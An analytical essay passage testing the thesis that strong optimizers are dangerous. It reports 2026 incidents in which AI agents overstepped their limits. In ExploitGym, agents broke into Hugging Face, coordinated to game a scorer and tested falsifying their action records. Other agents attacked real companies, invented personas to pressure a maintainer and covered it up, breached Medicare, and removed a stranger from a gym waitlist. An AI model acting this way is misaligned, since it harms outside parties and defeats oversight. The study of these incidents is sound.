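Training can greatly reduce these rates. According to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test (The Next Web, 2026). That score alone is weak evidence about behavior in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5 close to zero, but that it misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar ones. In their experiments, training on examples of an AI declining to misbehave lowered the rate from 22% to 15%, while training on examples that included its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. *Agentic Misalignment in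 Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in models from the leading companies, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. None of the four involves avoiding shutdown, so removing one drive has not removed misconduct in general.

The rate can also rise and fall as a single model is trained. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think the same 76 test questions at sixteen points in its training, and another AI judged whether its answers showed instrumental reasoning. The share that did was 25% after the model had learned from example answers and 38% after training on which answers people prefer. It peaked at 46% early in the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 12% by the end. Between the first measurement and the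 last, 13 answers stopped showing such reasoning and three started to, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The height of the peak is less certain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers there. In this small model, more reinforcement learning of this kind eventually reduced instrumental reasoning, at least in what the model wrote, whereas Palisade had suggested that such training might teach models to get around obstacles.

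Models also rank differently from test to test. Gemini models took the most shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the lowest rates in the role-reversal test. This comparison is rough because the model versions differ. Still, a general drive towards self-preservation should make the same models stand out more consistently.

Defenders of the thesis can point to *SchemeArena* (2026), where an explicit long-term goal raised the rate of scheming in four models from three developers to between 74% and 81%. Without a goal or added pressure, the rate was between 22% and 32%. The models behaved much alike in both conditions, which suggests that a strong enough goal can override differences in training. However, all four are older models, and at least the two Claude and OpenAI models predate the safety training that Kutasov and colleagues describe.

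When the official procedure was blocked, taking the credits would have solved the budget problem for any of the ten models, however it had been trained. Whether a model took them depended on how much weight it gave to the rules, and GPT-5.5 explained that the transfer needed approval it didn't have. Thorstad described this gap between what would help an agent and what the agent will pursue.

A defender of the thesis could reply that GPT-5.5's real target is to finish the task within the rules, and that the thesis was about targets that leave the rules out. If so, engineers can already train systems towards some useful targets that include the rules, which counts against the version of the thesis that says every useful target people can specify is dangerous. The evidence for this is still thin. GPT-5.5 had only 21 runs with the official procedure blocked, and a model that took the shortcut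 13% of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of never taking it in 21 runs. The tasks were also short and the gains small, so the results don't show whether a much stronger system with far more to gain would be as restrained.

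## What AI agents did outside their tests in 2026

The office tasks in *Instrumental Choices* ran on isolated machines, so no shortcut could hurt an outsider. But during 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got into real systems belonging to other people, mostly during tests, though nobody had asked them to attack those systems. These incidents are less clear evidence than an experiment, because several things went wrong at once and much of what outsiders know comes from the companies involved.

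### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent got a program with a known security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of secret data called the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from this test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

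Two reports on the break-in came out on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access to its records for six days, and they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

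According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's live dataset service, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that they launched the attack from a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

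Wijk and colleagues found that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly to learn how they would be scored. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were searching its datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the rules required them to use the specified flaw, and the makers of ExploitGym had unintentionally included programs for which that is impossible, perhaps 30% to 40% of the total. From a published paper about the test, the agents concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got the flag another way. They hoped that files at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked.

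Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. About 60 joined mainly because of the scorer, and about 30 joined mainly for solutions or the records of other agents' attempts.

In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag on the first evening, so the break-in was unnecessary. This is awkward for the thesis that strong optimization is dangerous, since a better-informed optimizer would have left Hugging Face alone. A defender can answer that the agents had no easy way to find out that there was no check, because submitting an answer ended the run, and that the information from the break-in would have been valuable if the scorer had worked as they imagined.

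In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it would have meant manipulating a real person. A scan of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

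Some of this resembles the basic AI drives. Two thirds of the 100 agents also wanted credentials or computing infrastructure in general, not all of it for a specific use. Self-protection is harder to find. Many agents risked their own runs in experiments that could only help others. One agent volunteered to try to reset its own machine, its run ended permanently, and the others warned each other not to repeat the attempt. An agent that cared only about its own score would take such a risk only if it had little left to lose. Some agents did reason that they had little to lose, while others wrote about fairness and helping their peers. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases.

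The figures on motives are rough. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report tells readers about anything important that was removed. The scale of the attack is better established than the reasons for it, because the messages survive.

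### Security tests that reached the wrong targets

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs had led to break-ins at three real organisations. In each of these runs, the model had to find a flag on a fictional company's network. The instructions said that everything was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, had left the connection open.

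The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that happened to share its name with the fictional one. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and in all four it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early on, its reasoning noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
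- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the test asked while mistaken about where they were. That fairly describes most of the third case, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which had realised its mistake and continued anyway. Anthropic also concedes that Mythos 5 went further than it wants its models to go. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

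The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. Between 25 and 28 July, some of them took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while trying to solve a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

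Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. The 21% figure overstates how often Mythos 5 began such behaviour independently, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond its limits. AISI doesn't think this explains everything, since the same behaviour appeared in some runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed. AISI also doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

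### Harmless requests

All the tasks so far were about attacking computers, so the agents' attacks are not very surprising. Evidence from tasks unrelated to security supports the thesis better.

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine as part of a test. It looked for statistics on a website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and broke in when the site blocked access to some of the information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes an email in which OpenAI told the Australian government that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent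 hacks Medicare web portal*.

Later disclosures revealed more incidents but added little to the known harm. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with misaligned agents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that another break-in, which affected the New South Wales government, had come to light only the week before. Documents that the Australian government released on 23 November mostly concern delays in reporting. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not report it until 10 September, and the news reached the prime minister's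 office nine days later.

Two of the earliest signs of trouble at OpenAI also came from routine work. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't open. It tried to break into an internal software store to reach the internet, but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file from a protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Agents in the same training experiment found notes like this and added their own. OpenAI traces the behaviour behind the July attack to these exchanges.

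An Australian man asked his AI assistant, which ran on a Claude model, to book him into a busy gym class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security agency, discussed the case in August, based on a report by ABC News. According to ASD (2026), the assistant reserved classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The harm was trivial, but it fits what the means branch predicts, because the assistant was pursuing a target about as innocent as a game of chess and removed a person who was in the way.

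### Which assumptions each case met

| Case | World access | Open-ended actions | Self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, against OpenAI's intention | Yes | Yes, agents planned around their own records, budgets and shutdown |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes, by mistake | Yes | In part, some models asked whether they were in a test |
| AISI's exercise | Yes, on purpose | Yes | In part, one agent left instructions for later agents |
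| Medicare portal | Yes, for research | Yes | None needed |
| Gym booking | Yes, from the user | Yes | None needed |

The first two columns are the same in every row because an agent without access to outside systems cannot cause an outside incident. The table therefore can't show that access makes an agent dangerous. Many runs had the same access and ended without incident, so access alone isn't enough to cause one.

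The last column is more informative. Most of the harm in these cases came from agents taking information or access that they needed for a task, which doesn't require an agent to have a model of itself. The clearest exception is the Hugging Face attack, during which agents worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of a way to do this. Even there, the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues saw was about fooling an automatic scorer, and hardly ever about hiding from people. So the cases support the part of the means branch about resources much better than the part about resisting interference.

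### Small targets and limited harm

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. A reader suggested that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explanation is close to Omohundro's argument and fits a pattern seen in cases from spreadsheets to gym classes, all of which can be explained without supposing that the agent had a malicious goal.

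Critics can attribute much of this behavior to the circumstances. In the largest incidents, developers had told agents to break into computers, removed the usual filters, and then given them impossible tasks or false instructions. In *Instrumental Choices*, too, agents took the most shortcuts when their tasks were blocked. But missing files and refused requests are common in ordinary work, and a website refusing a request was enough to trigger the Medicare incident. The circumstances therefore help explain why the incidents clustered in security tests, but they are a weaker reason to dismiss them.

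The rates were also low. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, and Anthropic found about one break-in per 23,500 runs. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. These rates are incompatible with the idea that today's agents do harm whenever it would help. But companies run so many agents that even very rare behaviour has affected more than 100 organisations.

Strength alone doesn't explain which models misbehaved. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI described to the investigators as highly persistent, and the rest ran on Sol. Outsiders can't calculate how often each model took part without knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI started. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents could already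 exchange notes and reach the internet, so it may have learned then that such methods work. At Anthropic, the newest of the three models was the only one to stop once it recognised a real target, though Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases.

People could still correct all of these agents, so premise 1 of the numbered argument failed. Hugging Face locked the attackers out, the maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI shut down its runs within an hour of the first alert. But correction sometimes came late. A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI did not notice the July attack until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended it. At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if the company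 hadn't reported it.

In these incidents, the agents mostly tried to get files. The known damage consists of stolen credentials and data, weeks of repair work, public distrust and a lost place on a waiting list. Nobody has reported a death or an injury. For the outcome described in the thesis to occur, agents would have to become too strong for anyone to lock out, and harming people on a large scale would have to serve their tasks better than the alternatives.

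## What observations would confirm or refute the thesis

The agents of 2026 did nothing worse than take files, which a believer in the thesis can explain by their weakness and a sceptic by their lack of any reason to do worse. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, says the two do not present "a testable theory that can be falsified with data." To meet that objection, supporters of the thesis have to predict something that supporters of a rival view don't.

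### Four rival claims

Four claims about the source of the danger compete with one another:

- Strength alone is dangerous, whatever an optimizer's target and whatever its outputs can reach.
- Strength is dangerous for almost any target, or any useful one, once the optimizer also has world access, open-ended actions and a self-model.
- The target decides. A strong optimizer is dangerous if its target leaves out what people need, and safe if it doesn't.
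- Agency decides. A strong system that only predicts or answers is safe until somebody builds an agent around it.

| Observation | Strength alone | Strength plus the three assumptions | Target | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A very strong optimizer with restricted outputs | Harm | No harm | Harm only if the target favours it | Harm only if it is an agent |
| A strong agent with a bounded target and wide access | Harm | Harm while further action still improves its chances | No harm if the target spares people | Harm |
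| The same agent under many unrelated targets | Harm under all of them | Harm under nearly all | Harm under some | Harm under nearly all |
| Strength rises while harm falls | Impossible past the threshold | Only if access, actions or self-models shrink | Possible if targets improve | Possible if systems become less like agents |

The top row is a severe test of the claim about strength alone, and the claim has arguably been failing it for decades, since chess programs reached world-champion level in 1997, as Grace notes, and have harmed nobody. A defender can save the claim only by saying that chess programs aren't strong in the relevant sense. Varying the target is the best way to test the claim about targets separately from the others. The bounded target is less useful, because an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips could do harm without refuting anyone's view.

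A decline in harm as models get stronger is the hardest observation to interpret. Some tests have already found that stronger models misbehave less, but the developers had also changed the training, so these tests don't isolate the effect of strength.

Grace describes what the world might look like if each gap she finds in the usual argument for catastrophe is real. If strong systems don't have to be relentless maximizers, AI systems might direct traffic, make films and try to make Walmart profitable, and rarely do anything shocking. Companies that want to build AI without agency would have no trouble doing so, and nobody would see an incoherent system make itself more coherent. If small errors in a target are tolerable, people who heard about a system's intentions couldn't guess whether it was an AI or a human. Anyone could check these predictions without a laboratory, but it would take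 many years. Even if all of them came true, a supporter of the thesis could say that systems were not yet strong enough to be dangerous.

### An experiment that crosses strength, target and access

A controlled experiment could distinguish between the claims faster by varying each factor independently. It might use a simulated town where residents need water, power and land, and operators can switch the AI system off.

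| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Strength | Three amounts of training from the same starting model |
| Target | Chess wins, digits of pi, exactly 32 paperclips, or the residents' health |
| Access | Answers in a fixed format, text that simulated staff read, or commands on a simulated network |
| Agency | One plan that others carry out, or a loop that acts and observes the results |

These settings give 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 72 conditions. The experiment can't easily vary the self-model, because current language models already have one.

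Thorstad's work on shutdown suggests that the experiment should also vary whether the operators ask the system to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running and still stop on request, so a test without a request can't show whether it would obey. A request also gives the agent information, since people who urgently ask a system to stop have probably noticed a danger. In half of the runs, the operators should therefore make this request and explain that residents will otherwise get hurt, which brings the number of conditions to 144.

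Each claim could fail in its own way:

- If the strongest systems do no harm when they can only give answers in a fixed format, strength alone isn't enough.
- If the strongest agents with full access leave the residents alone under most targets, the three assumptions don't make strength dangerous in general.
- If a system that aims at the residents' health hurts them as often as one that aims at chess wins, the target matters less than its supporters think.
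- If single plans do as much damage as agents in a loop, agency isn't what makes systems dangerous.

The three-assumptions claim also predicts that strength and access together increase harm by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a weak system with restricted answers does harm in 0% of runs, a weak one with full access in 2%, and a strong one with restricted answers in 0%. If the two effects added up, a strong system with full access would do harm in 2% of runs. A rate of 30% would strongly support the claim. Researchers would have to count attempts as well as successes, because a weak system may try just as often and fail.

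The researchers would also have to say exactly what they mean by seeking power and how it would lead to catastrophe, as Thorstad asks. In the town, they should measure whether residents lose what they need, since a system could gain power in the sense of the theorems and use it to help the residents. Thorstad also builds on Gallow's work to argue that nobody can derive dangerous behaviour from almost no assumptions about an agent. The derivation also needs assumptions about the agent's architecture, its capacity to learn and the environment that trained it. A report on the experiment should describe all three, because a result for one family of models may not hold for another. Thorstad points out that philosophers of science warn against drawing broad conclusions from a single study, so a different laboratory should repeat the work with different models.

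### What the experiment would cost and risk

If 300 runs of one condition produce no harm, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. Testing all 144 conditions this way would take 43,200 runs, or $864,000 at an invented price of $20 each. But Anthropic's review found about one break-in per 23,500 test runs. Ruling out a rate that low would take roughly 70,500 runs per condition, or about 10 million in total, and cost about $200 million. Training the models would add to the cost, and the strongest models, which matter most, would be the most expensive to train.

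The condition that combines the strongest model, a target that leaves people out and the widest access is both the most informative and the most dangerous. If the thesis is right, such an agent might escape from its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Researchers could start with weak models and stop at the first sign of trouble, but this protects them only if the first trouble is minor.

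Uncertainty about the thesis also makes it hard to judge how much performance developers should give up to make a system safer, a loss that Thorstad describes as a "safety tax". One of his examples is a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents not to care how long they keep running. In a simple grid game, such an agent chooses at random between a short game and a longer one, which it gets by pressing a button. If the short game yields one coin and the long one two, the agent averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always takes two. If the long game yields 100 coins, the agent averages 50.5 instead of 100. That loss might be justified if strong agents would otherwise do anything to resist shutdown, but unnecessary if they would stop when asked.

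### What "sufficiently" has to mean

Unless defenders of the thesis specify in advance how strong an optimizer must be to be dangerous, they can dismiss every harmless one as too weak. Grace finds the same problem in arguments that economic pressure or training will make AI systems more goal-directed. These arguments include no estimate of how strong the pressures are or how goal-directed a system must be to cause disaster, so nobody can tell whether the pressures will lead to disaster within any given time.

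"Much stronger than the humans who might want to correct it" is a better threshold than a number of bits, but it changes as people's tools improve. Grace points out that an AI agent that makes art would have been far faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with AI art tools in late 2022. A useful threshold therefore has to specify which people the system faces and what tools they have.

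Defenders of the thesis also have to avoid a circular definition. If "sufficiently strong" means "strong enough that it harms people", the thesis is true by definition and predicts nothing. Testers can avoid this by measuring ability and conduct separately. They could order a system to take over the simulated town while a trained team with specified tools tries to stop it, and call the system sufficiently strong if it wins 45 contests out of 50. They would then give the same system an unrelated task, with no mention of taking over, and observe its conduct. The thesis predicts that systems that pass the first test will also do serious harm in the second, without being told to. If several such systems did no harm under a wide range of targets, defenders would have to lower their confidence in the thesis instead of raising the threshold to 50 out of 50.

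### Why harm might appear suddenly

Defenders of the thesis have a reason to expect little warning. In the earlier example of disabling an override, an attempt was worthwhile only if its chance of success was above 97%. An agent whose chance rose from 10% to 50% and then to 95% would comply each time, then resist once it reached 98%. Until then, its record would look the same as that of an agent that would never resist.

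*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* argues that only the real situation can test a theory of how a system will behave once it sees real ways to subvert humanity. People can build simulations that the theory treats as equivalent to the real situation, but these don't test the theory itself. The paper adds that first scientific theories often fail such tests, and that here "you die if you get it wrong", so nobody can retrain the system and try again.

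This reply is coherent. A dam, for example, can stand for decades until a flood overtops it. But engineers can learn how strong the dam is beforehand by testing the concrete and measuring the pressure, and people can also test parts of the defenders' calculation. It depends on the chance of success and how the gain compares with the downsides, so the same switch should occur with small prizes. An agent that gives rules no weight should take another team's computing credits whenever it is nearly certain to get away with it, yet some current models leave them alone. A defender may answer that a far-sighted agent behaves well over small prizes to keep people's trust for a larger one. If so, good behaviour should decline when the agent has no later opportunities to protect.

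### Whether present systems are evidence at all

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope think current systems give strong grounds for optimism. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Developers can read and change every parameter of a neural network, and can reset a model and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Belrose and Pope also argue that training would tend to dismantle any circuitry used for secret plotting, because that circuitry could be put to more productive use.

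Ruthenis (2023) accepts much of this in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* but denies that it refutes the older fears about AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with the general abilities of a human mind). Those fears concern agents that model the world and plan as people do, with greater power and different values. Ruthenis concludes that if language models can't plot in secret, they aren't that kind of system, and studying them teaches us as little about AGI as studying gorilla brains teaches us about winning a philosophical debate with a human. In this view, the same limit on ability keeps language models safe, even at a thousand times their size, and prevents them from ever inventing whole new fields of science. Researchers who remove that limit will also remove the safety it provides, perhaps with a small design change that nobody thinks worth a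 new safety analysis.

The argument makes the thesis very hard to test, because it treats any safe system as a kind the thesis doesn't cover. But it also leaves the thesis open to evidence in a way that Ruthenis may not have intended. The language-model agents of 2026 planned attacks, shared work and tried out ways to falsify records of their actions, so they have at least some of the abilities that Ruthenis thought language models lacked. If they are the kind of system the thesis warns about, their conduct is evidence, including the many cases in which they held back.

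Several readers objected when the essay appeared. One thought "nearly no data" was an overstatement, and expected better evidence from careful experiments on models deliberately given a dangerous trait than from watching ordinary chatbots. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be accurate but mostly stood by it. The first reader also gave a 15% chance that AI will automate research while still being unable to plan without writing out its reasoning. Another reader thought the chance was much higher. If AI does have that limitation, people could look for harmful plans in the text before anyone acted on them, provided the text reflected the system's real reasoning. A third reader doubted that it would by default.

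Byrnes asked the optimists Belrose and Pope to say in advance that their essay wouldn't apply if developers train the most powerful future AI in a substantially different way. He has in mind a system that keeps learning as it thinks, like a brain. Once such a system had learned something new, it would no longer be quite the system that testers examined. Defenders of the essay can answer that developers could still inspect and edit the system directly, but as Byrnes says, that would take a new argument. Optimists should name the design changes after which their evidence no longer counts, and believers in the thesis should likewise say how strong an optimizer must be for its harmless behaviour to change their minds.

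### How far one harmless system should move a believer

Suppose a believer gives the thesis a 90% chance of being true, and a powerful new system then works for a year without harming anyone. If the thesis is false, the believer puts the chance of such a year at 99%. If the thesis is true, the chance is also 99% for a system below the threshold, but only 10% for one above it. The believer thinks there is just a 5% chance that this system is above the threshold. Then:

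chance of a harmless year if the thesis is true = 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.946

new confidence = (0.90 × 0.946) ÷ (0.90 × 0.946 + 0.10 × 0.99) ≈ 0.896

The believer's confidence falls from 90% to 89.6%. Most of the result depends on the 5%:

| Chance that the system is above the threshold | Believer, starting at 90% | Sceptic, starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.6% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 83% | 5.8% |
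| 95% | 57% | 1.6% |

Observing more systems of the same strength adds little evidence. If ten equally strong systems all run for a year without causing harm, the believer's confidence in the thesis falls only to 89.5%, because if one is too weak for the thesis to apply, they all are. Testing a stronger system would be more informative than testing an eleventh system of the same strength.

The believer's calculation is correct, but without an agreed threshold, the believer can choose 5% again for each later system. Sceptics can protect their view in a similar way. Suppose a sceptic thinks that a theft of files by an AI agent is 60% likely if the thesis is true and 40% likely if it is false. The theft then raises the sceptic's confidence in the thesis only from 10% to 14%.

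The starting probabilities also need a defence. Some people arrive at a high one by counting the possible goals of an AI system and finding that most are bad. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject one such argument, that AI systems will probably deceive us because many more possible goals are compatible with deception than with honesty. If they are right, a believer who relied on that count should start well below 90%.

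### Tests that models recognize

A named threshold is of little use if the system can recognize tests. In the bottom row of the table, the system is almost certainly strong enough. Suppose the harmless year was a test, and a dangerous system would recognize it 90% of the time and then behave perfectly. Such a system's chance of passing rises from 10% to 91%, so the believer's confidence falls only to 89%, rather than to 57%.

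Current models often recognize tests, and OpenAI's models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of one. Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse, as when Claude Mythos 5 took the real internet for a fake one. Researchers therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. They could compare runs in which a model voices suspicion with runs in which it doesn't, or watch what models do in ordinary use. Ordinary use is more convincing evidence because there is no test to notice, but it offers fewer chances to do something catastrophic, and nobody should create such chances on purpose.

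### A confirmation that nobody could record

The most extreme confirmation of the thesis would be human extinction, which nobody would survive to record. Suppose a thousand planets each build a very strong optimizer, and 900 of these optimizers destroy their planet's inhabitants. Historians on the other hundred planets would find that no optimizer had ever wiped out their species, just as they would if such systems were perfectly safe.

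But the thesis claims that strong optimizers harm humans, which they could do without killing everyone, and survivors could record that harm. Strong evidence for the thesis would be agents with unrelated targets repeatedly holding off their operators for weeks, or killing people who were in their way, and doing so more often as they became stronger. People disagree about whether to expect such warnings before a catastrophe. If the first system to see a real opportunity can also seize it, there may be none. Defenders who expect no warnings can't count the break-ins of 2026 as early signs of catastrophe. Those who do count them should become less confident if much stronger agents stop causing such incidents, unless they can show that the agents are only hiding them.
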